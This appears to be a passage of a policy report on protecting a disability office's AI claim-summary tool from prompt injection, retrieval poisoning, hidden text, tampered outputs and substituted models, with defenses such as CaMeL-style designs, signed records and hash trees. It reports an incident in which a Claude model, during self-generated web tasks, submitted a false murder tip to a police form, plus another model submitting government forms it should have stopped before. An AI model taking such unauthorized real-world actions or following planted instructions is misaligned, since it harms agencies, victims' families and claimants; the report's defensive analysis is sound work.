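Scores near zero are good news, but they depend on which attacks the test includes. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models also let through less than 1 percent of the attacks that people devised in a public competition. Kurakin and colleagues ran their experiment partly to test whether such results meant the problem was solved, and their attacker still succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios.

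### False passages in a searched collection

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of planting false text in a collection that a model searches. (Such systems are commonly called RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation.) The researchers chose a question and a wrong answer, then planted texts meant to make the model give that answer. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, the model gave the chosen answer 90 percent of the time. The defenses they tried were not enough to stop the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one planted text per question and reported that its attack worked better than earlier ones.

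The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. A planted passage therefore just has to rank near the top for one question.

This risk to the disability office depends on who can add to its collections. Outsiders aren't allowed to add to the policy manual, so a false passage there would be an unauthorized edit, which the hash check before each use would catch. But the office invites claimants to add to the claim files. If it indexed all 40,000 files together so the tool could look up similar cases, a passage from one claimant's letter could appear in another claimant's summary.

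The office can prevent that by giving each claim its own index, so that a false letter can affect only the claim it belongs to. The tool can then no longer draw on similar past claims, although officials could still search for them on a separate screen that doesn't feed the summary. The office should also ask the same question about a vendor's reference library, since the vendor may let outside authors contribute or copy material from the web.

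A claimant can influence an AI system's summary even through a single claim file. Suppose five of the 25 documents are letters from the claimant's friends, all with the same account of how long the claimant can stand. An official reading them in a row might notice that they share whole phrases, but a summary might include only the statement that "several sources" confirm the limit. The tool should therefore show who supplied each statement, so that the official can see that five of the six sources on standing are the claimant's friends and the sixth is a physician. The friends may still be right, so the official still has to weigh what they wrote.

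### Images and scans that software misreads

Image software can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In a claim file, faint marks around a "2" might make text recognition return a "7", while an official reading the page still sees a "2". Because the marks were on the page when it arrived, the hash of the scan matches and the conversion record is correct. An ordinary smudge can have the same effect, so the office may never learn whether anyone intended the error.

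A file can also contain text that software reads but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé. The office can remove most hidden text by converting each page to an image and running text recognition on it, so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. This adds a processing step and some reading errors, and it doesn't remove visible instructions, such as one on page 19 of a long report.

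The clerk's check described earlier, for pages where two text recognition programs disagree about a number, also catches doctored images if the marks make only one of the programs misread the number. An attacker who knows both programs could try to make both misread it. For a number that decides the claim, the easiest reliable check is for the tool to show the official that part of the original page beside the extracted value, so the official can read the "2" directly. Kurakin and colleagues attacked models with text only, so their success rates shouldn't be applied to images.

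### Defenses that rely on the model

The simplest defense is to mark untrusted text. The software puts the claimant's letter between labels, and the model has standing instructions to treat anything between them only as evidence. David C reports that Microsoft found some marking techniques make attacks harder, and that simple tags around outside text can help too. Marking takes almost no effort, so every office should do it, but the model can still follow an instruction inside the labels.

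Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) lists several methods, including StruQ and SecAlign. The agency gets this protection by choosing a well-trained model. Its main expenses are the price of the model and retesting whenever the vendor changes it. As the paper's title suggests, a model may learn what attacks usually look like without learning to tell instructions from data. It might then miss an attack in unfamiliar wording, or ignore an honest request such as "please disregard my earlier form". The results for Gemini 4 Argon probably show how much such training can currently achieve against a determined attacker. It did much better than older models but still failed in a third of the scenarios.

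A third option is a detector, a separate program that examines each document and flags likely attacks. The crudest kind looks for known phrases, and David C advises against depending on it because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Detectors that use their own model are harder to fool, but an attacker who tries many versions of an attack can still get past them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cautions that a detector that scores ten percent better on a fixed test is usually no harder to evade for an attacker who adapts to it.

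*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports campaigns of 500 rounds in which researchers attacked chat systems directly, trying to make them reveal a secret. The strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A test that stopped at 200 rounds would have given them a perfect score. Only a filter on the system's output kept the secret through all 15,000 attacks against it. Such a filter works well when its designers can specify exactly what to block. The disability office has no list of wrong summaries to block, so it would need other output checks.

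### Defenses that limit what the model can do

Because the model might still follow a hostile instruction, David C relies more on ordinary software to limit the consequences. He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Under this rule, once the tool has read a claimant's letter, it can't edit the policy manual, order a medical examination or mark a claim as approved, because the claimant can't do those things either. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds whatever the letter contains, as long as the code has no mistakes. The rule makes the tool less convenient. If the tool used to schedule examinations automatically, for example, a clerk now has to approve each one.

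More elaborate designs separate planning from reading. One of the first was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. In these designs, one model receives only the official's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks which values came from untrusted documents, and blocks any use of those values that the agency's rules forbid.

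Suppose the official asks the tool to copy the physician's standing limit into the claim worksheet. The plan is to open the form, find the limit and enter it. If the form also contains an instruction to approve the claim, that instruction can't add a step to the plan, because it never reaches the planning model. Even an attacker who completely controls the reading model can't add a step without finding a flaw in the software or the rules. However, the tool can't handle requests whose next step depends on what the documents say, and someone has to write and maintain the rules.

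However, the guarantee covers only actions, and the disability tool mainly produces a summary. The hostile sentence can't approve the claim, but it could still make the reading model return "2 hours" when the form lists six. If the tool's whole job is to read 25 documents and describe them, most of the risk lies in the reading, so an office could buy a design like CaMeL and still get a misleading summary.

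The office could reduce that risk by having the model read each document separately. For each one, the model would fill in a short form with numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list, and the software would reject anything else.

| Document | Standing limit | Source | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 hours | Physician | 1 |
| 17 | 6 hours | Therapist | 3 |
| 22 | 2 hours | Claimant's representative | 1 |

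An instruction in document 22 might corrupt its own row, but it couldn't change the therapist's "6 hours" or make the tool leave document 17 out, so the official would see the conflict. The model processes about the same amount of text as before, so it needn't use much more computing. The main drawback is lost detail, because a numeric field can't hold "two hours on a good day, and none after a bad night". If the office adds a free-text column for such detail, a hostile instruction in it can reach whichever model writes the final summary. A reasonable compromise is to show the free text to the official as a direct quotation and keep it away from that model.

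### What a detector's alarms would mean

Because hostile documents are rare, most alarms from a seemingly accurate detector can be false. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000,000 documents a year are hostile, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 hostile documents and 9,999 others, so only about 1 alarm in 112 will be real.

The office would get about 40 alarms every working day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly seven hours a day, which is roughly a full-time job. The employee doing it would find a hostile document about every third day. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it closely.

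| Hostile documents caught | Honest documents flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 1 in 1,001 |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps staff more than catching the last few attacks would. One method is to raise an alarm only when two detectors both flag a document. If each performed as above and their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 81 hostile documents and flag only about 100 honest ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, since an attacker has to evade all of them at once. In practice the two detectors' mistakes would overlap, because a sentence like "Please disregard my earlier form" could easily trigger both.

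The last row of the table is the most worrying. In it, attackers have learned to evade the detector, which now catches 10 percent of hostile documents instead of 90. The total number of alarms falls only from 10,089 to 10,009, which nobody would notice, so the office can't tell from that number whether its detector still works. It has to test the detector regularly on known hostile documents, including new ones, and count how many it catches.

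False alarms also affect honest claimants. With 25 documents in each claim, a 1 percent error rate would put at least one false alarm in about 22 percent of claims, or nearly 9,000 a year, if the errors occurred at random. Suspending all of those claims would do more harm than most of the attacks. It would be better for the tool to leave the flagged document out of the summary and show a prominent notice of the omission, with a request that the official read the document directly. Honest claimants would then lose nothing, and the whole office would have about 40 more documents to read each day.

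The detector could also be stricter where a hostile text would reach more people. Documents entering a shared reference library affect many claims, and few enough arrive that the office can have someone check every alarm.

### Whether the problem can be fully solved

David C thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. In his view, all defenses that rely on the model try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. Agencies should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and accept that some risk will remain. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

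The best reply is that, in tests, attacks that worked easily on leading models in 2023 mostly fail on the best ones today, and a risk can be small enough to accept without being proven zero. People still use email even though spam never disappeared. But spam filters deal with millions of nearly identical messages, while a person attacking a disability claim needs only one letter to work. The November 2026 results also fit David C's view better than the hopeful one, because stronger attacking models undid part of the defenders' progress.

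Designs like CaMeL offer firm guarantees without fixing the model, which is what David C recommends. They therefore bear more on whether an agency can build a safe system than on whether a model can be made safe. The word "never" is harder to defend. Using it means assuming that future models will keep handling instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and developers might find another way to build them.

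At the disability office, the harm from a successful attack depends on whether the official can check the summary against the file. If the official has the relevant pages in view and time to read them, a manipulated summary is one more piece of bad evidence. But if the office relies on the summary instead of the file, it is depending on no attack ever succeeding, and the evidence doesn't support that assumption.

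### A false tip that arrived through the proper channel

False information can also arrive when nobody is trying to steer an AI system. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was the police site, where the model filled out a form for public tips, indicating that it might know something about a murder listed there.

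Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic published its account on October 9 and disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes the police as saying that "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

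None of the defenses against prompt injection would have applied, because the tip contained no hidden instruction and came through the police's own tip form. If the police had been using an AI tool to summarize tips, it could have listed this one as a possible lead alongside tips from real witnesses.

The incident was an accident and involved a single tip, but someone could deliberately use the same abilities to flood an agency with plausible statements. The disability office might receive a report, with a name and a date, that a claimant has been seen working on a building site, and have no way to tell whether a person wrote it. Limiting how many forms one sender can submit would slow a flood but wouldn't stop a single false report.

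The office can't verify a million documents a year by telephone, but it can verify the few that come from an unconfirmed sender and would change the result if true. Until someone has called, the tool should keep such a document out of its recommendation and show it to the official with the label "sender not confirmed".

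## Protecting outputs and keeping a record that exposes changes

Even if every document in claim 30718 is genuine and the AI tool summarizes them all correctly, someone could change the summary before the official reads it. The office has only about 160 summaries a day to protect, compared with 4,000 documents, but each summary influences a decision more than most single documents do.

### Where an output can change

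The summary first goes from the model to the case system, usually through connecting software that reformats it and files it under a claim number. An intruder who controlled that software could change the recommendation or attach the summary to the wrong claimant. Encrypting the connections wouldn't prevent this, because the software has to read the text to reformat it.

The program that displays the summary might also cut off the last lines, hide a warning or show an old version. A malicious browser extension on the official's computer could change "2 hours" to "6 hours" on the screen without altering the stored copy. An investigator who checked only the stored copy would miss the change.

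Anyone with permission to edit the case file could change the saved summary before the official opens it or after the decision. For example, an employee who had approved a weak claim might rewrite the summary before an audit to make the approval look reasonable.

Finally, a vendor could use a different model from the one the office tested, perhaps a cheaper one when demand is high. The office's test results would then no longer apply to the summary, even though nobody had altered it.

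### The signed output record

The office can detect most of these changes by creating a signed record when each output arrives. The record works like the intake manifest, but it also covers the model's inputs and how it ran. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Field | Entry | What it helps an investigator show |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and output | Claim 30718, summary 1 | That the summary belongs to this claimant |
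| Input documents | 25 documents, manifest hash a41d | Which version of each document the tool had |
| Retrieved passages | 5d08 from document 14, c92b from the policy manual, nine others | Which passages went into the prompt, and which did not |
| Prompt template | Version 12, hash 3e70 | Which standing instructions applied |
| Model | Vendor's name and exact version number | Which model the vendor reported using |
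| Settings | Temperature 0, limit of 600 tokens, seed 4471 | Whether someone changed how the model ran |
| Output | Hash e8f3 | Whether the saved summary is the one that arrived |
| Time | March 20, 2026, 2:15:31 p.m. | Whether the summary came before the decision |
| Signer | Output service, key 9 | Which system vouched for the record |
| Signature | Covers every field above | That nobody has changed any field since |

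Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices.

Suppose the claimant appeals in November, and the saved summary says he can stand for six hours. An investigator first hashes the summary. If the result isn't e8f3, someone changed the text after the office signed the record. If the hash matches, the investigator looks up passage 5d08. If the passage says two hours, the mistake happened between the prompt and the signature, so the investigator checks the model, its instructions and the vendor's software. If the passage says six, the investigator follows the conversion records back to the clinic's form. If 5d08 isn't in the list, the search failed to return it.

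The investigator can do this only if the office has kept the texts, because nobody can turn a hash back into a document. The texts take up little storage space. If each prompt and its summary together took up 200 kilobytes, a year's 40,000 pairs would need 8 gigabytes.

The strength of the record also depends on who signs it. If the office's own service signs the summary on arrival, the signature shows what arrived, but not what the model wrote. A vendor's signature would also reveal changes made between the vendor and the office. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An office should ask for the vendor's signature to detect tampering by outsiders, and use other methods to check the vendor.

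The case system should verify the signature and the claim number before it displays a summary. If either check fails, the official should work from the documents until someone finds the cause. When the official decides, the system can add the hash of the displayed text to the decision and have the official sign both. This links the decision to one summary, even if the tool later produces another. These signatures don't protect against the malicious browser extension, so the office also has to control what officials can install and compare a sample of screens with the stored text.

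An investigator might run the model again to see whether it produces the same summary. According to Song, this works for someone who has the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed, which the customer of a closed commercial model never has. An office that runs an open-weight model itself could try it, but small rounding differences between machines can change a word, so a different summary wouldn't prove tampering.

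### Checking an output before the official sees it

A signature on a wrong summary is still valid, so the office also needs to check the content. The easiest check is to require a fixed format, like the short form suggested earlier for single documents. The recommendation would have to be "allow", "deny" or "more evidence needed", and the standing limit would have to be a number from 0 to 8. This would catch garbled output and stray text, but it would miss an "allow" that should have been "deny".

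A filter checks the tool's output for content that should never appear, such as another claimant's name, a web link, or computer code that the case system might run. Filter rules like these are reliable because the office can state them exactly. They belong under control SI-15, which isn't in any baseline.

Matching each fact to its source is more useful for catching a wrong summary. The model must give a short quotation, a document number and a page for each fact. Ordinary software then looks for the quotation on that page and compares any number in the summary with the number in the quotation. If the summary contains "can stand for 6 hours" and cites page 1 of document 14, the software finds "Stand: 2 hours in an 8-hour day" and flags the conflict.

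Some quotations will fail the check for harmless reasons, such as a word split across two lines. With ten quoted facts in each summary, the office would check 400,000 quotations a year. If 0.5 percent failed for harmless reasons, staff would get 2,000 false alarms a year, or about eight every working day. The software can avoid many of these by ignoring line breaks and extra spaces, but it should never ignore a difference between digits.

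An exact quotation can still mislead. The words "able to stand for six hours" might come from a sentence that begins "Before the accident, he was". The software should therefore show the official the whole sentence, with a link to the page. The office could also use a second model to judge whether the source supports the summary, but a hostile document could mislead that model as well.

Matching also can't find what the model left out. If the therapist's letter says six hours and the summary omits it, every quotation in the summary can still match its source. The software can search the claim file for words such as "stand" and "standing", then list the documents containing them that the summary doesn't cite. Many will be irrelevant, so this works best for the two or three facts that usually decide a claim.

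### Proving which model ran

The model field in the signed record contains whatever the vendor reported, and there is some evidence that sellers misreport which model they provide. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official service but about 37 percent through the resellers.

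The researchers excluded official services and openly documented distributors, which are where an agency should normally buy. Their findings are therefore a reason to avoid unofficial resellers, but they don't show how often official vendors substitute models. An official vendor could still have a financial reason to use a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one. An agency can check for this in three ways.

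#### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The office checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends the claim file.

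For the attestation to be evidence about the summary, the attested hash has to cover either the model file or software that checks the model file before loading it. Otherwise the vendor could run the approved software with a different model. The protected software should also create its own signing key and include the public half in the attestation, so that the office can connect each signed summary to the attested machine.

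Protection now slows processing only slightly if the software is well configured. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the amount of work an Nvidia H100 processor could do by 4 to 8 percent. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1 to 3 percent with good settings and 30 to 40 percent with poor ones. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, and tested only speed, not security. Even so, an office that produces 160 summaries a day would hardly notice the slowdown.

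The security is less certain. In research first disclosed in 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. With a stolen key, they passed Nvidia's attestation while running software with no protection. A dishonest operator who did the same could run any model and still present a valid attestation.

The processor makers don't plan to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) classifies physical attacks as outside what its product is meant to stop, and Intel (2025) took the same position. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real fix requires hardware changes, but an attacker needs direct access to the machine, so a well-guarded data center is much harder to attack.

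An attacker doesn't always need physical access, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. An office that relies on attestation should therefore ask which processors the vendor uses and where they are. It should also accept attestations only from a list of machines in known data centers, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. The office must still trust the company that guards the data center, which may be the vendor.

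#### Mathematical proofs of computation

In principle, the office could avoid trusting the hardware. The vendor would publish a commitment to its model, similar to a hash of the weights. With each summary, the vendor would send a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that text from that prompt. Checking a proof is fast, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

Making the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 400-token summary would take about 12 days.

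Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports needing 40 to 64 times less proving time, per parameter and token, than an earlier system called zkLLM, though part of the gain came from newer hardware, and Sable doesn't hide the weights. Song's system took 450 seconds of processor time to make a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. An ordinary computer can check one of its proofs in about 10 milliseconds. If each summary needed one such proof, the office's 160 summaries would take 20 hours of processor time a day. That is feasible, but the model is far smaller than one an agency would want to use for summarizing medical files.

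*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The vendor commits to the whole computation and then reveals a small part for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method relies on different models leaving measurably different traces, which is a weaker foundation than cryptography.

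A valid proof also may not show that the advertised model produced the output. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), these proofs typically show only that some set of hidden weights produced it. The office would need evidence that the committed model is the one it tested. It could, for example, require proofs during its own acceptance tests and compare the commitment in those proofs with the one in later proofs.

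Song's system also allows some errors so that an honest vendor doesn't fail because of rounding. At its default settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. If that limit were lowered to a tenth, proofs would take about 6.6 times as many resources. The change that matters most to the disability office, from "2" to "6", alters one token out of 400, and Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee.

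#### Audits for a substituted model

An office can also send test questions and judge from the answers whether the right model wrote them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit of 200 requests that costs less than $0.16 in fees. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and uses it to measure how unlikely each answer is. An honest vendor's settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the auditor adjusts for that first. Answers that still stand out probably came from another model.

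When a vendor secretly used another model for 10 percent of requests, the audit caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But it never caught the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was an older release of the same model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the audit works only for open-weight models.

The audit can also raise false alarms. It wrongly flagged one of 26 honest services 6.9 percent of the time, the highest rate in the group. An office that audited such a vendor every month would have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone.

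Some AI tools act mainly by choosing which other software to use. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies models from those choices. Its audit caught every substitute in 630 pairs of models, with a false alarm rate of 7 percent when an honest vendor had added its own instructions.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six earlier audits, including AgentProv, on services that write computer code. All six falsely accused an honest vendor under at least one legitimate configuration, and three rejected the vendor every time it turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. A longer audit can make the problem worse, because it measures harmless differences between configurations more precisely. When the researchers compared services against a single standard setup, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37 percent.

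One method lists every configuration the vendor may use and rejects the vendor's claim about which model it runs only if none of them explains the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method averaged above 0.99 at telling real models from substitutes, while earlier methods averaged below 0.77. It hasn't been tested on summaries of claim files, but an agency can borrow the idea by listing the permitted configurations in the contract for use in any audit.

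An audit provides evidence about a service over a period, but it can't show which model wrote the summary for claim 30718. For an office with an ordinary commercial vendor, a reasonable choice today is a signed output record, a contract that fixes the model version and configurations, and an audit every month or so. Attestation is worth adding if the system has a high integrity rating or the office has reason to distrust the operator. Proofs of computation aren't yet practical for models of the size the office would use.

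### Logs that show when someone has rewritten them

If someone deletes both the summary of claim 30718 and its signed record, no signature is left to check. An intruder who controls the signing service could also replace an old record with a false one and sign it. The office can expose both kinds of tampering by keeping the records in a log whose entries depend on each other.

The simplest version is a hash chain. The software calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

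new hash = hash(previous hash + new entry)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Deleting an entry or changing the order has the same effect. Anyone who knows the latest hash from before the change can recalculate the chain and find that the result no longer matches.

The drawback is that checking one entry can require the whole chain. For example, an appeals body might need 32 megabytes of hashes to confirm that an early entry belongs to a log of 1,000,000 entries, even if the log stores only a 32-byte hash for each one.

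A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this much easier. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats the process until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, an appeals body that has entry 3 and the root needs only three more hashes:

| Step | The checker has | The log supplies | The checker calculates |
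|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash of entries 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Hash of entries 3 and 4 | Hash of entries 1 and 2 | Hash of entries 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Hash of entries 1 to 4 | Hash of entries 5 to 8 | The root |

If the calculated root matches the known one, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it. Each step doubles the number of entries covered. Twenty doublings cover 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of 1,000,000 needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The appeals body doesn't see any other claimant's data.

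A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. This lets an auditor confirm that the office has only added to the log.

#### Who should hold the root

An administrator with full control of the log could change one entry, recalculate the whole tree and present the new root as the real one, and every proof would then pass. The tree is therefore useful only if someone outside the administrator's control already has the earlier root.

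The office could send the root each evening to its inspector general and to another agency. It could even publish the root, which reveals nothing about any claimant. A year's 250 roots would take up 8,000 bytes. The roots expose changes only if the recipients compare new ones with old ones, preferably with software that does so automatically. The recipients should also compare roots with each other, in case an administrator sends them different versions.

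Someone can still rewrite entries made since the last root went out. That could be as many as 160 summaries if a root goes out daily, or about 20 if one goes out hourly. The outside copy also sets an independent limit on how late an entry could have been made, which helps if someone has changed the clock on the signing computer.

A log can't show an entry that the software never made. The case system can largely solve this problem by displaying a summary only after it receives proof that the matching record is in the log. Someone who wanted to leave no record would then also have to get the summary to the official another way.

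### What agencies have to keep

Federal rules require agencies to keep security logs and official records. An AI tool can produce material that counts as either, both or neither.

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), memorandum M-26-14, replaced the previous logging rule on May 22. It covers civilian agencies' systems, including ones that contractors run for them. Agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Timestamps must be consistently accurate, and the logs must help identify data that someone has accessed, modified or destroyed.

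The memorandum doesn't list prompts, retrieved passages or AI outputs among the things to log, so an agency could comply without being able to reconstruct any summary. It expects logs to be "regularly hashed for veracity", but only from the third of four maturity levels. Agencies have 320 days to reach that level after CISA releases detailed guidance, which it did in August 2026, so the deadline falls in June or July 2027. Some agencies may well be late. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports a December 2023 GAO finding that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline under the old rule.

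FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, has a separate requirement for vendors. Its *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) calls for "centralized, tamper-resistant logging." A vendor could meet this requirement by restricting who can edit the log, so an office that wants a hash tree and outside copies of the root should require them in the contract.

A year is also too short for many appeals and audits. OMB recognizes that other rules may require agencies to keep material longer, and for AI the main one is the Federal Records Act. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained how that law applies in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on August 21. Whether something is a record depends largely on how the agency uses it, including whether officials relied on it to make a decision.

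| Material | Likely status under the guidance | What the disability office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary saved in the claim file and used in the decision | Record | Keep it as long as the claim file |
| Standing instructions that the agency wrote | Probably a record | Keep every version |
| Prompts saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Record | Keep them with the summary |
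| Log of what users did in the AI tool | Record once the agency captures it and uses it for official business, such as an investigation | Keep it anyway, for as long as an appeal is possible |
| Commercial model that the agency hasn't significantly modified | Not a record | Record the exact version, because the vendor may withdraw it |

The guidance also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A records officer could classify the summary as intermediary to the decision letter and delete it the day the letter went out, which would leave an investigator with nothing to compare with the hash. The office's own policy should prohibit this. The schedule for the claim file suits the summary better, because officials relied on the summary.

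Leaving the only copy with the vendor is another risk. NARA doesn't necessarily treat information on an outside AI platform as received by the agency. The information becomes more clearly the agency's when an employee saves it in an agency system and uses it for official work. The office should therefore copy each prompt, output and signed record into its own system automatically. NARA's guidance doesn't require hashes or signatures, because it leaves security to other rules.

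### Correcting and deleting personal data

A log that nobody can change seems to conflict with a claimant's right under the Privacy Act to ask an agency to amend an inaccurate record. The office may also have to delete data it should never have collected or whose retention period has ended. OMB told CISA to provide advice on keeping logs from capturing data unlawfully, which is easier than removing the data later.

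The solution is to keep the documents and summaries, with any personal data they contain, in a separate store. For each one, the log holds only a hash, a time and a random reference number. A corrected summary, like a corrected document at intake, becomes a new entry linked to the old one. To delete a document, the office removes it from the store and adds a log entry with the time, the legal reason and the name of the person who approved it. The old hash stays in the log, so every proof still works. An investigator can then tell an authorized deletion from one that somebody tried to hide.

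A hash of very short data can reveal the data. If the log contained a hash of just the standing limit, anyone could hash the numbers 0 to 8 and see which one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible for anyone without that number. It stores the number with the item and deletes both together.

Backups make deletion harder, since the office may have dozens of copies of a claim file. It can encrypt each file with a separate key and destroy that key when the file is due for deletion, which makes every copy unreadable at once. This makes the keys extremely valuable to an attacker, who could wipe out a claim file by destroying its key, so two people should have to approve each key's destruction.

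Once the office has deleted the physician's form, nobody can check whether the summary described it correctly, so the office should normally wait to delete it if the claimant has an appeal pending. A claimant's request also doesn't by itself allow an agency to destroy a federal record, because NARA must approve the schedule for disposing of it.

### When an output comes back as an input

Suppose the wrong summary of claim 30718, with its six-hour limit, stays in the file. Two years later the office reviews whether the claimant is still disabled, and the tool indexes the whole file again, including the old summary. The tool may then report that "a previous assessment" found a six-hour limit, and an official may take that as confirmation from a second source.

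Integrity checks make this mistake more convincing because the old summary has a valid signature from the office's own service. If 1 in 100 summaries contains an error and a fifth of claims come back for review or appeal, 80 of each year's 40,000 summaries would return to the tool with errors.

CISA's logging guidance treats AI outputs as derived data, which can't replace the original event records, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Agencies should "preserve the relationship between the original record and the derived output". CISA wrote this for AI tools that analyze security logs, but it applies just as well to claim files.

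The office can label every AI output as derived when it signs the record and keep those outputs out of the search index. If officials need the tool to use an earlier summary, the software should follow the summary's output record back to the original passages and give the model those instead. In this case it would retrieve passage 5d08, which contains the two-hour figure.

Labels are easy to lose, however. An official might copy a sentence from the summary into a decision letter, which would go into the file under the official's name. A medical consultant might read the letter and repeat the six-hour limit in a new report. No software can reliably trace that sentence back to the AI tool. The best protection is to require that any fact that decides a claim come from someone with direct knowledge of it, such as the physician who examined the claimant. The tool could then cite the consultant's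 report for the consultant's own findings, but not for a limit the consultant had only read about.

The same rule should apply before the office uses old summaries to train a model, because their errors could then affect every claim.

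## Whether the deciding official can catch a tampered output

Agencies often count on the official who decides a claim to catch a bad output, and OMB requires suitable human oversight of high-impact AI. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't do the oversight such policies expect of them. Whether officials in the disability office can do it depends on what they can see and how much time they have.

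### What the official would need

Suppose the physician's form in claim 30718 says the claimant can stand for at most two hours, and an intruder changes the AI system's finished summary to say six. To catch the change, the official must have access to the form, time to read it, and some reason to check the standing limit, and must know that the limit matters. The official must then feel free to reject the recommendation.

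A weakness at any of these steps can make the check fail. If officials opened the form in half of such claims, found the right line 80 percent of the time, noticed the conflict 90 percent of the time and acted on it 90 percent of the time, they would catch only about 32 percent of the altered summaries.

Even a careful official can catch a change only if the file still contains something that conflicts with it.

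| What someone altered | What the official would find in the file |
|---|---|
| The finished summary | A form that still gives two hours |
| The text extracted from a scanned form | Two hours on the scan, but six in the extracted text |
| The stored form itself | Six hours on the form, perhaps with a conflicting letter from a therapist |
| The search index, by deleting a letter | The letter, but only by reading documents that the summary doesn't cite |
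| The policy manual | The false rule, which looks genuine to anyone who doesn't remember the real one |

The official is therefore most useful for catching changes to the summary. The office has to rely mainly on its hash checks to detect changes to the stored form and the manual.

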